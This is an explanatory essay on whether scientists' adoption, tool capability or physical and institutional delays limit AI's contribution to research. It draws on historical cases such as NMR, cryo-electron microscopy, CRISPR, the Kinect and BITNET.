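# Is Adoption by Scientists the Bottleneck on What AI Does for Research?

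## What does it mean to say that adoption is the bottleneck?

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) in two main forms. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general system trained on text and code, and a researcher can ask it to summarise papers, write software or suggest an experiment. A specialised model does one scientific task, such as forecasting the weather. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

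Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast two views in *AI in Science*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to let biology make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The economist Daron Acemoglu leaves AI's effect on the scientific process out of his growth estimates because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years.

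Some of this disagreement is about AI itself, and the rest is about what has to happen between a capable tool and a discovery. Some economists, computer scientists and policymakers claim that the tools are already good and that the limit now is how quickly researchers and institutions adopt them. If they are right, a science ministry should spend its money on training and support. If the tools are still not good enough, it should pay for better ones or wait. If the pace of research depends instead on how long it takes to breed mice and approve grants, neither kind of spending will do much.

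### From a question to an accepted result

Agrawal and colleagues describe research as a sequence of stages, though real projects often double back. A team reviews the literature and data, generates a question, finds an idea that might answer it, designs something specific to try, tests it and writes up the result. Their running example is a team looking for a small-molecule drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The question may come from noticing that no known molecule does so. The idea defines a space of molecules worth searching and what would count as success. The team then designs particular candidates and tests them by physically measuring how well they bind.

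AI can help at any of these stages, but it helps more at some than at others. LLMs help with reading, brainstorming, analysis code and drafting. Specialised models have done most at the design stage, where there are too many possibilities for a person to search and plenty of data to learn from. AI can even help find research questions. In one case that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan started from the fact that a defendant's face predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. They had an algorithm alter mug shots to make the defendants look more likely to go free. The algorithm had found a pattern, but people were needed to describe it, and they said the faces had become better groomed and fuller.

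After a result is written up, reviewers and readers have to check it (verification), and the field has to accept it and build on it (absorption).

Agrawal and colleagues calculate a team's overall productivity by multiplying its productivity in the four middle stages (question, idea, design, test), so a bad stage lowers the total. It also means AI can help without making anything faster. If AI doubles the chance that a molecule sent for testing will work, the same chemists running the same number of tests at the same speed will find twice as many that work.

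### Five things people call adoption

A good deal of the argument over adoption comes from people using the word for different things.

In its weakest sense, adoption means access, as when a university buys licences or a company puts a model online. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, do not count access as adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that even when a product is free and instantly available, people need time to change their habits and learn its risks.

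Occasional use comes next, and it produces impressive but rather misleading statistics. Their essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A few months later, Narayanan and Kapoor gave a similar figure in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) for ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. These figures describe the general public and are already old, but the same gap between trying a tool and relying on it exists among scientists.

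Depth of use is how much of a project someone does with AI. One chemist might ask an LLM to tidy a paragraph, while another has it write the analysis code, run it and propose the next experiment. A survey that asks "Do you use AI?" counts both as users, so it doesn't measure this difference.

Adoption can also mean reorganising the laboratory around the tool. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman counts only one of its six modules, drug design, as AI. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and put veterinarians on standby.

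Finally, people say that a field has "adopted" AI when it accepts results made with AI, which can happen well after researchers start using it. When Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computer calculation, mathematicians argued fiercely about the proof. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the mathematician William Thurston, who thought that few people doubted the theorem but that they wanted a proof a human being could understand.

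Adoption here means researchers and institutions taking up a tool in their own work, from first access to regular use. Depth of use is a separate quantity, and acceptance of results counts as absorption. Reorganisation is harder to classify. A workable test is whether the change would be worth making without the AI. Rebuilding a laboratory's workflow around a model's suggestions would be pointless without the model, so it counts as adoption. Pre-approved protocols and a veterinarian on call would speed up any drug laboratory, even one that had never used an LLM, so most of what Capable did looks more like removing physical and institutional delays.

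### When a limit is binding

A binding constraint is the limit whose removal would raise research productivity most if the other limits stayed the same. Research productivity means discoveries or useful results per unit of research effort, not the number of papers.

The bottleneck in a process is the step that limits total output, which isn't necessarily the slowest step. In a bakery, for example, dough might rise for twelve hours overnight and then bake for forty minutes. The baker can leave dough for two hundred loaves to rise at the same time, but her oven holds only twenty. Halving the rising time wouldn't let her sell more loaves the next morning, while a second oven would let her sell twice as many if she had the customers. A shorter rise would only help someone who needed one loaf quickly.

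Whether a fifteen-month wait for a grant decision is a bottleneck depends on what else the scientist can do in the meantime. If she has other funded work, the wait delays one project and takes little effort. If her laboratory sits idle, or if her next three projects all depend on this one's result, the wait holds up much more of her research. So a list of how long things take in science isn't enough to identify the bottleneck.

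Constraints also interact. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the gain from better AI is larger when more of the scientists are expert in using it. Better tools and wider adoption each make the other more valuable, so choosing between capability and adoption is partly a false choice. It still makes sense to ask which is worth improving next.

### Diffusion as the slow part

*AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case that adoption is the bottleneck. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from laboratory to society into four steps. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns those methods into products that people can use. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use one. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, and it may require new laws, norms and kinds of organisation. Each step has its own speed limit,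 and the benefits come at the end. The two expect the whole process to take decades.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David told it. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing it until they redesigned the factory floor around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each one has to learn for itself what the new tool is good for.

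None of this requires AI progress to stall, though many readers have missed that. In the *Guide*, Kapoor and Narayanan told people who had warmed to their thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed that they had misunderstood it. They said that impacts would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against the thesis either. In May 2026 they repeated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that products, workflows and regulation stand between a new capability and its economic effect. They allow that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve their own design.

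The publisher Tim O'Reilly summarizes this argument by saying that adoption, not innovation, sets the pace of technological change. This is fair to the essay, but it leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the outside world also limits innovation itself. Learning how drugs or economic policies work requires trying them on people, and societies will not allow unlimited experiments of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor are also writing about the whole economy, and much of their evidence for slowness comes from hospitals, courts and self-driving cars, where mistakes hurt people and regulators are watching. A theoretical physicist with a laptop faces very little danger or regulation of this kind, so the argument needs separate support before it applies to science.

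### The view that the tools are not good enough yet

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the diffusion explanation "cope" for missing capabilities. Following the researcher Steven Byrnes, he points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Companies also hire strangers all the time, even though it is hard to tell who is good and the risk is considerable. He argues that an AI that matched a skilled employee would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel concludes that if firms are not taking on AIs in bulk, the AIs do not yet match skilled employees.

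Patel also gives a laboratory example. At a dinner, a biologist told an AI researcher that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because nobody is going to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He argues that people are valuable because they learn such tasks on the job from a few words of correction.

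I find this the most useful case in the whole dispute, because both sides can claim it.

This case is the most useful one in the dispute because both sides can claim it. Patel sees a missing capability, since the model cannot learn on the job, while Narayanan and Kapoor could just as easily see a missing product, since the method exists but nobody has fitted it to this laboratory. Either way, the obstacle is the work of fitting a general tool to a particular place. An AI that learned the way a new colleague does would need almost none of that work, which would remove much of the delay in diffusion.

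Patel's other arguments are weaker. He points out that AI companies' revenues are tiny beside the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn, but the diffusion view also predicts low revenue. His comparison with immigrants fits science less well than office work. Unlike an AI model, a new postdoctoral researcher can do physical work, can sign for a hazardous chemical, and joins an institution long organized around people like her. Patel was writing about the models of December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. If missing capability explains slow uptake, depth of use should therefore have risen steeply through 2026, even without new training for scientists or changes to the rules.

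### Mice, grants and ethics boards

Blekhman thinks both camps have misidentified the bottleneck, at least in biomedicine. A grant, if awarded, takes 12 to 18 months from submission. Recruiting patients takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease models give no meaningful results until the animals are old. Ethics boards, contracts between universities, visas and peer review all add delays. AI currently improves almost none of this. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's timeline, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law.

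Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), applies the same law field by field. He sorts the obstacles to research into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. AI mostly addresses the first two. In pure mathematics those might make up 90% of the bottleneck, which would allow a tenfold acceleration. In commercial aviation he puts the share that AI can address at perhaps 30%. Even a perfect AI would speed up the field by only about 1.4 times, because people would still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. Drugs and materials have a similar problem, because candidates designed in hours still need years of synthesis and trials.

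These percentages are illustrations, as Duraisamy acknowledges. He warns that the categories overlap and that the proportions could shift once AI crosses some threshold. Blekhman's 5% also looks low as a measure of how much of a project AI can affect, since it covers only reading and hypotheses, while his own list of useful AI tasks includes data analysis and modelling. The bakery example illustrates a deeper problem. Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to the length of one project, but a laboratory that runs several at once can become more productive without finishing any of them sooner. It can also choose better experiments, a gain that is included in the multiplication in *AI in Science* but not in a count of months.

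A stronger argument for the physical-work view than its arithmetic is that slow physical work limits what AI can do in the first place, as well as what happens to its suggestions afterwards. Duraisamy estimates that the data behind AlphaFold took something like 100,000 PhD-years to produce, and he credits AI's success in short-term weather prediction to more than fifty years of work on simulators and on ways to combine them with sensor data.

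Blekhman is closer to the diffusion view than his title suggests. Like its proponents, he draws on economic history, citing the long wait before computers showed up in productivity figures, and concludes that the gains came when organisations restructured their work. He differs in his first priorities, which are funding decisions within four weeks and quicker ethics review. He does not expect a better model to deliver either.

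### Pushing on a string

US senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds asked for ideas on how to accelerate American science. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (30 June 2025) advised them not to encourage scientists to adopt AI. Adoption had already quadrupled across 20 fields in a decade, they wrote, and scientists who use AI publish more, collect more citations and lead teams sooner. They expected more incentives to achieve little because, in their view, the researchers who can use AI productively already do, and the others either work on problems where it does not apply or lack the expertise to use it properly. They wanted public money to improve the quality of adoption through training, good practice and error-checking, because careless use had already produced flawed papers in many fields and more papers do not guarantee more progress.

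Narayanan and Kapoor have thus argued both that slow diffusion holds AI back and that science is adopting AI too fast. They discuss this at the end of *Could AI slow science?*, published the following month. In a market, a firm that deploys a bad AI product loses customers or reputation, and other firms see this and slow down. Science lacks this feedback. A researcher whose model contains a subtle error gets the publication and the credit now, and the error may be discovered years later or never. Adoption happens separately from quality control, and much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up production in these conditions to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

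The vocabulary of *AI as Normal Technology* makes the two positions compatible. Individual use can spread quickly while the other parts of diffusion (code review, training, and university hiring and promotion rules) change slowly. These slower parts hold back individual use in business but not in science, so mistakes accumulate in science.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay holds that people need a long time to learn what a new tool is good for, while the letter to the senators assumes that the scientists who could benefit have already worked it out. These can hardly both be true of LLMs in 2025. The quadrupling doesn't settle the question, because it comes from counts of papers that used any kind of AI between 2012 and 2022, mostly before LLMs were in general use, and such counts don't measure how heavily scientists used it. The letter is persuasive that subsidizing access alone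 would achieve little, but much less so that little remains to gain from more use. The training it recommends would presumably turn some non-users into users.

### What evidence would tell the positions apart

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan pairs each step of the chain with a way of measuring it. Benchmarks measure methods. Uplift studies, which compare professionals working with and without a tool, measure products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators show whether organisations have adapted. Science has the first three measures but no good equivalent of the fourth, because there is no agreed way to count discoveries, only papers.

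An ideal experiment would randomly assign laboratories to use either the latest model or one from a year or two earlier. Half of each group would also get training and an engineer to help rebuild their workflow. The experiment would follow all the laboratories for several years and have outsiders judge their findings.

| If the experiment showed that... | it would favour |
|---|---|
| training and help raised results more than the newer model did, and the gain grew with time | diffusion as the limit (*AI as Normal Technology*) |
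| the newer model raised results sharply, with or without help | capability as the limit (Dwarkesh Patel) |
| both helped computational groups and neither did much for groups that depend on animals, patients or instruments | physical work and institutional delay (Blekhman, Duraisamy) |
| papers multiplied in every group, but solid findings rose only where the training covered methods and checking | quality of adoption (Kapoor and Narayanan's letter) |

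Short of that, there are rougher signs to look for. If depth of use jumps within weeks of a model's release, users were probably waiting for a more capable model. If an unchanged model becomes more valuable to the same laboratory over several years, the laboratory probably needed time to learn and reorganise. A university that halves its ethics-review time could check whether heavy AI users and everyone else both speed up, as Blekhman's argument implies they should.

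Scientists' own reasons for not using AI are harder to interpret than they seem. A biologist may say that she tried a model and found it unreliable. Her experience is evidence for Patel's view if the current model fails her in the same way, but it is evidence for slow diffusion if she last tried one two years and several models ago.

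## How long did earlier scientific instruments take to spread?

When a scientist doesn't use an AI tool, it is hard to tell whether they are slow to adopt it or right to wait. Older instruments are easier to judge because historians know what each one could do in a given year. Nuclear magnetic resonance took about fifteen years to get from its first demonstration to ordinary chemistry laboratories. Cryo-electron microscopy took about thirty years to reach most structural biologists, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR took two or three to spread through biology. These times differ mostly because some tools took longer to become good enough, and scientists took up all three within a few years of that point.

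### Nuclear magnetic resonance

Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to work out how a molecule is put together. Some atomic nuclei, including those of hydrogen, behave like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field they absorb radio waves at a frequency that depends slightly on the electrons around them. The National Academies' *Instrumentation for a Better Tomorrow* illustrates this with ordinary alcohol, whose hydrogen atoms sit in three different positions and so produce three groups of peaks. Chemists can tell which atoms are neighbours from the finer splitting within each group.

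The physicists Edward Purcell and Felix Bloch discovered nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in 1946. They wanted to study nuclei, and chemists had little reason to be interested until around 1950, when physicists noticed that the resonance frequency varied with a nucleus's chemical surroundings. In the early 1950s a few chemists built their own spectrometers. Freeman's *When Chemists First "Discovered" NMR* describes one such group in Oxford.

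In 1952 Varian Associates began selling an NMR spectrometer, the HR-30. According to the American Chemical Society's *NMR and MRI*, it was difficult to operate. The later HR-60 could solve more problems, but it was enormous and most chemists couldn't afford it. NMR was already valuable to the few chemists who had access to it. In 1955 William Dauben at Berkeley and Elias Corey at Illinois became the first chemists to use it to work out unknown structures.

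Varian started work on a cheaper NMR spectrometer in 1957. The resulting A-60, introduced in 1961, measured only hydrogen, which was what organic chemists mostly needed. Bible (1970), in *NMR Instrumentation since the Varian A-60*, credits it with making routine use of NMR possible in many laboratories, but adds that both the machine and the technique still had a number of difficulties.

Price, size and ease of use all improved at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Teaching helped too. Varian's staff knew physics and electrical engineering, while their customers were mostly organic chemists. John D. Roberts, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked with James Shoolery at Varian to bridge this gap in expertise, and Roberts's research and teaching showed other chemists what the instrument was good for. Jody Roberts's thesis *Instruments and Domains of Knowledge*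 (2002) follows NMR through the *Journal of Organic Chemistry* from 1956 to 1969, and argues that chemists did more than accept or refuse a finished product, because they negotiated with Varian over what kind of instrument the spectrometer was.

The length of the lag depends on which machine counts as the first product. A timeline in Spectroscopy World's *Spotlight on nuclear magnetic resonance* lists the A-60 as the first high-resolution NMR spectrometer and leaves out Varian's earlier models. By that timeline, chemists had nothing to buy for fifteen years and then adopted the A-60 at once. If the count starts with the HR-30, one of those earlier models, most chemists ignored a commercial product for nine years. That makes them look slow, but the machine they first declined was hard to run, and a later one cost too much.

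### Cryo-electron microscopy

An electron microscope uses a beam of electrons instead of light and can resolve much finer detail. However, its vacuum dries out biological molecules and its beam destroys them. In the early 1980s Jacques Dubochet and his colleagues in Heidelberg learned to freeze a thin film of water so fast that it turned to glass rather than ice crystals. Molecules in the film kept their natural shape. By 1984 the group had published clear images of frozen viruses.

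Each image was still very faint, because a stronger beam would have ruined the sample. Joachim Frank developed software that combined thousands of pictures of identical molecules at different angles into one three-dimensional shape. In 1990 Richard Henderson used electron microscopy to obtain a near-atomic structure of a bacterial protein, but that protein forms flat crystals, and most proteins do not.

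For the next twenty years the method worked best on large or symmetrical objects such as viruses. Most proteins came out as blobs, and critics called the field "blobology". To locate a protein's atoms, biologists used X-ray crystallography, which required crystallizing the protein first. That could take years, and sometimes it never worked.

The camera was a large part of the problem. Photographic film was slow to work with, and digital cameras turned the electrons into light before recording them, which blurred the picture. Direct electron detectors, which became commercially available around 2012, register the electrons themselves. They are also fast enough to record each exposure as a series of frames, which software can line up to correct for the molecules' movement under the beam. At the end of 2013 a team led by Yifan Cheng and David Julius in San Francisco published the structure of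 TRPV1, the protein that responds to heat and to chilli peppers, without needing to crystallise it. The resolution was 3.4 ångströms (about a third of a nanometre). By 2020 researchers were publishing more than a thousand cryo-electron microscopy structures a year.

In this case, a technical improvement ended the wait, not a fall in price. The best microscopes cost several million dollars, and that became the next obstacle once demand grew. Shared facilities made it smaller. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health funded three national centres that offered visiting scientists microscope time and training. Such centres would have helped much less in 1995, when most visitors would have got only a blurry shape.

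### CRISPR

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from the immune system bacteria use against viruses, spread quickly by comparison. A short guide sequence leads a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and biologists use the cell's repair of the cut to disable or rewrite a gene. Zyontz (2019), in *Running with (CRISPR) Scissors*, compares it to find-and-replace in a word processor. In this analogy, earlier editing tools could search only for the first three letters or so of a word, so they also changed other words that began the same way.

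Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier showed in June 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen DNA in a test tube. By January 2013, teams led by Feng Zhang at MIT and George Church at Harvard had made it work in mammalian cells, including human ones. Biologists were ready for it. In the University of Utah's *Running with Scissors*, the biologist Jamie Gagnon recalls that he and his colleagues were already editing genes with the previous generation of tools. They had the problem, the cells and most of the skills, and CRISPR gave them a much easier method. Zyontz gives the example of a mouse that researchers can modify to model lung cancer, which one person designed with CRISPR in four months. Such a mouse had once taken a large team a decade.

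CRISPR was also unusually easy to obtain. Its inventors gave their versions to Addgene, a non-profit repository that sends plasmids (small rings of DNA, here carrying the instructions for the editing system) to academic laboratories for $65 each. Scientists did not have to negotiate a contract with the inventor's university. CRISPR rose from 0.1% of Addgene's orders in 2012 to about 18% in 2015, and by the end of 2016 researchers had published more than 4,500 articles related to it. Addgene has now sent more than 300,000 CRISPR plasmids, according to its *What's New in Genome Editing* (2026).

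Even so, very few of the people who might have used CRISPR did so in the first years. *Who Tries (and Who Succeeds) in Staying at the Forefront of Science* (Thompson and Zyontz, 2017) matched Addgene's orders to scientists' publications. *Samantha Zyontz on CRISPR adoption* (2018), a post on the innovation law blog Written Description, gives the figures. Of 164,993 US authors who published in genetic engineering, 1.81% (about 3,000) ordered CRISPR tools between 2012 and 2014, and 11.30% of those (about 340) went on to publish with them. The true share of users was probably higher, since one person can order for a whole laboratory and some projects would have taken longer to publish.

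The study also found that scientists of similar standing were equally likely to order CRISPR wherever they worked in the United States, so cheap plasmids had solved the problem of access. But their chances of publishing depended on local expertise. Being in an area that specialised in editing mammalian cells helped with mammalian work, and being near specialists in bacteria helped with bacterial work. This is good evidence of a real adoption problem, because everyone was buying the same tool at the same price. It fits Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to the US senators that incentives to adopt would achieve little by themselves, but it fits less well with their belief that the scientists who could benefit from AI are already using it. Many of the biologists who tried CRISPR and failed could presumably have succeeded with an expert nearby.

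### Who supplies the know-how

Zyontz then asked where teams got this expertise. She looked at 611 papers that applied CRISPR to 228 human diseases between 2013 and 2016, and reconstructed the publication records of their 3,019 authors. She counted authors as outside tool specialists if they had published on CRISPR before publishing anything on the disease.

Some diseases are harder to work on than others for biological reasons. Scientists can take blood cells out of the body, edit them in a dish and put them back, but they have to edit muscle and brain cells in place, which means getting bulky molecular machinery into them. Zyontz found that outside specialists made up 33% of the authors on papers about the harder diseases and 22% on papers about the easier ones.

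Yoshio Koyanagi's laboratory in Kyoto, for example, ordered CRISPR from Addgene and adapted it without outside help for an early study of HIV, which infects cells that are easy to edit. But Charles Gersbach's group at Duke, which studied muscular dystrophy, could not get CRISPR into the nuclei of muscle cells, so it brought in Feng Zhang, one of the tool's inventors. Together they treated the disease in a mouse.

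In the difficult diseases, the specialists' share of authors rose after a field's first CRISPR paper. Zyontz's explanation is that each success led to a harder experiment, such as moving from mice to dogs. If she is right, a field can still need expert help after its researchers have learned the basics, because they attempt harder experiments as their skill grows.

Her finding is better evidence of where specialists go than of how much they add, because all 611 papers she studied reported successes. She could not check how many teams failed for lack of a specialist, or whether the teams that had one would have failed without them. She also tried a second measure of difficulty, whether the affected cells multiply by themselves, and found no significant link.

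In her doctoral thesis, *Making the cut* (2019), Zyontz reports that after CRISPR arrived, a larger proportion of gene-editing scientists worked on mammalian cells, and that new authors entering the field may account for most of the increase. A tool could therefore become common without many established researchers changing their habits.

CRISPR also still requires know-how more than a decade after the first experiments. *CRISPR-GPT Turns Novice Scientists into Gene Editing Experts* (2025) reports that biologists take weeks to learn, design and carry out an experiment, and that beginners often edit few of their cells successfully. The article describes an AI tool, built partly from years of expert discussions, that guides a researcher through the process in as little as a day. Such software may eventually take over some of the specialists' work.

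### A games console in the laboratory

Microsoft's Kinect, a device for playing video games without a controller, let two economists study what happens when expertise is built into a tool.

Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox console, on 4 November 2010. Within about a week, a Spanish student, Héctor Martín, had won a prize for software that let other computers read its data. Researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had previously needed custom algorithms, and often a special camera costing $10,000 to $20,000. The Kinect cost $150, did much of the processing itself, and produced output that a novice could use, though it worked badly in bright sunlight.

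Nobody in the field had expected this, so it is something like an experiment. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) followed computer scientists and electrical engineers from four years before the launch to four years after. They matched each researcher who worked on motion sensing with others who had similar publication records, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics, then compared how the two groups changed.

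After the Kinect launched, people who had already worked on motion sensing published 9% more papers than their matches. People who came to the subject only after the launch published 65% more. Their yearly average rose from 1.07 papers to 1.68, while the comparison group's fell from 1.09 to 1.02. Both the experienced researchers and the newcomers also branched out into more varied topics. One engineer who had studied sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants.

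The 65% probably overstates the Kinect's effect. Furman and Teodoridis identified newcomers as researchers who began publishing on motion sensing after 2010. Some may have been about to expand their work anyway, with a new grant or a larger group, and matching on their earlier records would not account for that. The newcomers also published more on other subjects. Furman and Teodoridis interpret this as a wider benefit of the technology, but it could also have happened because the newcomers' output was already going to rise. This problem affects the 9% for established researchers less, since their place in the sample did not depend on what they did later. Both figures are based on paper counts, so neither measures research productivity directly.

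The effect of the lower price is also difficult to separate from the effect of the convenience. Furman and Teodoridis think the saving in expertise mattered more, because even a $10,000 camera is a small part of the cost of running a computer-vision laboratory. But they concede that outsiders, the group with the large effect, might never have experimented at the old price. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), an earlier paper on the same event, Teodoridis found that the fall in cost made specialists in motion sensing less necessary to a team. Specialists from other areas joined in, usually through a colleague with broad knowledge who connected the fields.

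CRISPR and the Kinect were both cheap and easy to order. Biologists still needed someone who knew how to make CRISPR work in a difficult cell, whereas Microsoft's engineers had already done most of the equivalent work for motion sensing. Zyontz ranks tools by how much knowledge the user has to supply, and points out that a tool's makers can reduce that amount by improving it. The A-60 did this for NMR, which then required much less knowledge from its users.

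### Slow adoption or an unfinished tool?

NMR and cryo-electron microscopy took decades to spread mostly because the instruments took that long to finish, not because scientists were slow to accept a good idea. Measured from a usable tool to its common use, the adoption lag was only a few years for NMR after 1961 and for cryo-electron microscopy after 2013. Uptake jumped when the instruments changed, and nothing suggests that chemists or biologists became more open-minded in those years.

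An instrument becomes usable at different times for different scientists. NMR was usable for a physicist in 1946, for a chemist willing to build a spectrometer in the early 1950s, and for an ordinary organic chemist in 1961. CRISPR appeared in HIV research in 2013 but not in publications on Huntington's disease, which affects brain cells, until 2017. A survey in 2015 would have counted most Huntington's researchers as non-adopters, though they may well have been keen to use CRISPR and waiting for someone to work out how to get it into neurons.

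Users do much of the work of developing scientific instruments, so the wait for an instrument to spread can't always be divided into a period of development followed by a period of adoption. In 1976 Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, published a study of 111 innovations in four kinds of scientific instrument, including NMR spectrometers and electron microscopes. He found that users, rather than manufacturers, had built and tested the first version of about 80% of the innovations that users considered significant improvements. Typically a scientist needed something better, built it and told colleagues, and a company later turned it into a product.

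Slow adoption can therefore keep a tool unfinished, because fewer users make fewer improvements and give manufacturers less reason to invest. The modest sales of the HR-60, for instance, helped persuade Varian that a market existed for a cheaper machine. Manufacturers also do much of the work on reliability, cost and convenience, the improvements most chemists had been waiting for, so von Hippel's count doesn't prove that manufacturers matter little.

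AI probably depends less on scientists for its improvement than earlier instruments did, at least in the case of LLMs. A company that sells to hundreds of millions of people will keep improving its models whether or not chemists use them. But it has less reason to fit a model to one laboratory's microscope slides, the job that Patel thought nobody would do. Von Hippel's findings suggest that the scientists in that laboratory are the most likely to do it.

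### The tools that nobody remembers

All three of these instruments led to Nobel Prizes, so they are a biased sample. Historians write about tools that succeeded, and in hindsight the scientists who hesitated to adopt them look slow. Nobody calculates the adoption lag of instruments that turned out to be useless, although the scientists who ignored them were exercising the same caution.

When tools improve quickly, waiting is sometimes the efficient choice. In gene editing, TALENs were named "Method of the Year" in 2011, and CRISPR overtook them within months. A laboratory that spent 2012 mastering TALENs learned some things that would still be useful, but waiting turned out to be a good decision for one that did nothing and ordered a $65 CRISPR plasmid in 2013.

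The sample therefore cannot show how often scientists are wrong to wait, but it suggests that once ordinary researchers can afford and operate an instrument, fields that already need it adopt it within a few years. The dates of common use below are approximate because no one has measured the spread of all three instruments in the same way.

| Instrument | First demonstration | Usable by ordinary researchers | Common use | What ended the wait |
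|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | 1946 | 1961 | Mid-1960s | A smaller, cheaper machine that chemists could run themselves, helped by teaching |
| Cryo-electron microscopy | 1984 | About 2013 | Late 2010s | Better detectors and software, then shared facilities |
| CRISPR | 2012 | 2013 for easily edited cells, later for others | About 2015 | A much easier method and $65 plasmids, with specialists' help for difficult cells |

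## How long did software, networks and statistical methods take?

Most chemists of the 1950s could not have bought an NMR spectrometer, but anyone can copy a statistical formula or free software at almost no cost. If scientists leave a tool like that unused for years, price can't be the reason, so the delay is better evidence about their habits and institutions.

That argument mostly holds, but free tools spread more slowly than one might expect. In cancer research, new statistical methods that one person could use alone took about five years to become established. Another method, which required a clinical team to change its routine, was still rare after almost thirty years. An early academic computer network took about five years to reach half of the universities in its main study. These times are no shorter than those for CRISPR, or for NMR after 1961.

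### BITNET

BITNET gave academics email, mailing lists and file transfer. The City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981. BITNET was open to all scholars, while some other networks of the time served narrower groups such as defence researchers. By the end of the 1980s it was the largest academic network in the world. Records survive of when each university joined.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) used these dates to study 270 US universities that published in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Three universities had joined by the end of 1981, 66 by 1984, 183 by 1987 and 225 by 1990.

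The two economists then asked whether a pair of universities published more joint papers once both were connected. They compared these pairs with pairs in which one or both universities were still unconnected, and allowed for changes in each department's research spending and number of doctoral students. Connecting both universities raised the chance of a joint paper in a given year by about 40%, though that chance was low to begin with, at roughly one in 750 for an average pair. Collaboration began to rise in the year after both had joined and rose much further over the next two, but part of that delay is the time it takes to do and publish research.

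Universities chose when to join the network, so an ambitious new dean, for example, might have led to both the connection and the additional joint papers. This is less likely because joint papers were not already increasing before the connection, and connecting only one of the two universities made no difference, as one would expect if researchers were using the network to talk to each other.

The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into thirds by their earlier federal research funding and found that collaboration between the top and middle thirds rose by 133%, with no clear gain between pairs of top universities. The middle universities also published more papers overall after joining, while the others did not. A likely reason is that top universities had the grants and expensive equipment, and researchers elsewhere could now analyse the data remotely.

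The effect was largest between top and middle universities in the same area, such as MIT and Northeastern in Boston. These researchers could already meet in person, so email seems to have worked best alongside personal contact. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many of the coauthors had once worked at the same institution, usually as professor and student. As with CRISPR, people got more out of a widely available tool if they already knew the right colleagues.

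Other work suggests that scientists outside the elite gained most. Agrawal and Goldfarb cite sociologists who found that heavy network use was more strongly associated with high output among "peripheral" scientists, in fields from oceanography to mathematics. This is only a correlation, and productive scientists may have had more reason to send email.

This doesn't prove that BITNET increased the total amount of research, because the seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, so more joint papers meant fewer of another kind. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, looked at patents, which have no such limit. Inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly in new teams and on subjects close to science, but corporate inventors without university ties did not.

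### From statistics journals to medical papers

Statisticians publish new methods in their own journals, which few doctors read. In 1994 Douglas Altman and Steven Goodman tried to measure how long these methods take to reach medical research. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reports their finding that a paper on a new technique took four to six years to receive 25 citations, while an article explaining a technique could receive 500 in the same time. Researchers evidently cite the explanation they learned from, so citations of the original paper understate how many people use the method.

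A delay of four to six years was shorter than earlier ones. In 1958 Kaplan and Meier published a way to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The method is now routine in medicine, but medical journals cited the paper only six times in its first ten years. Altman expected such delays to keep shrinking.

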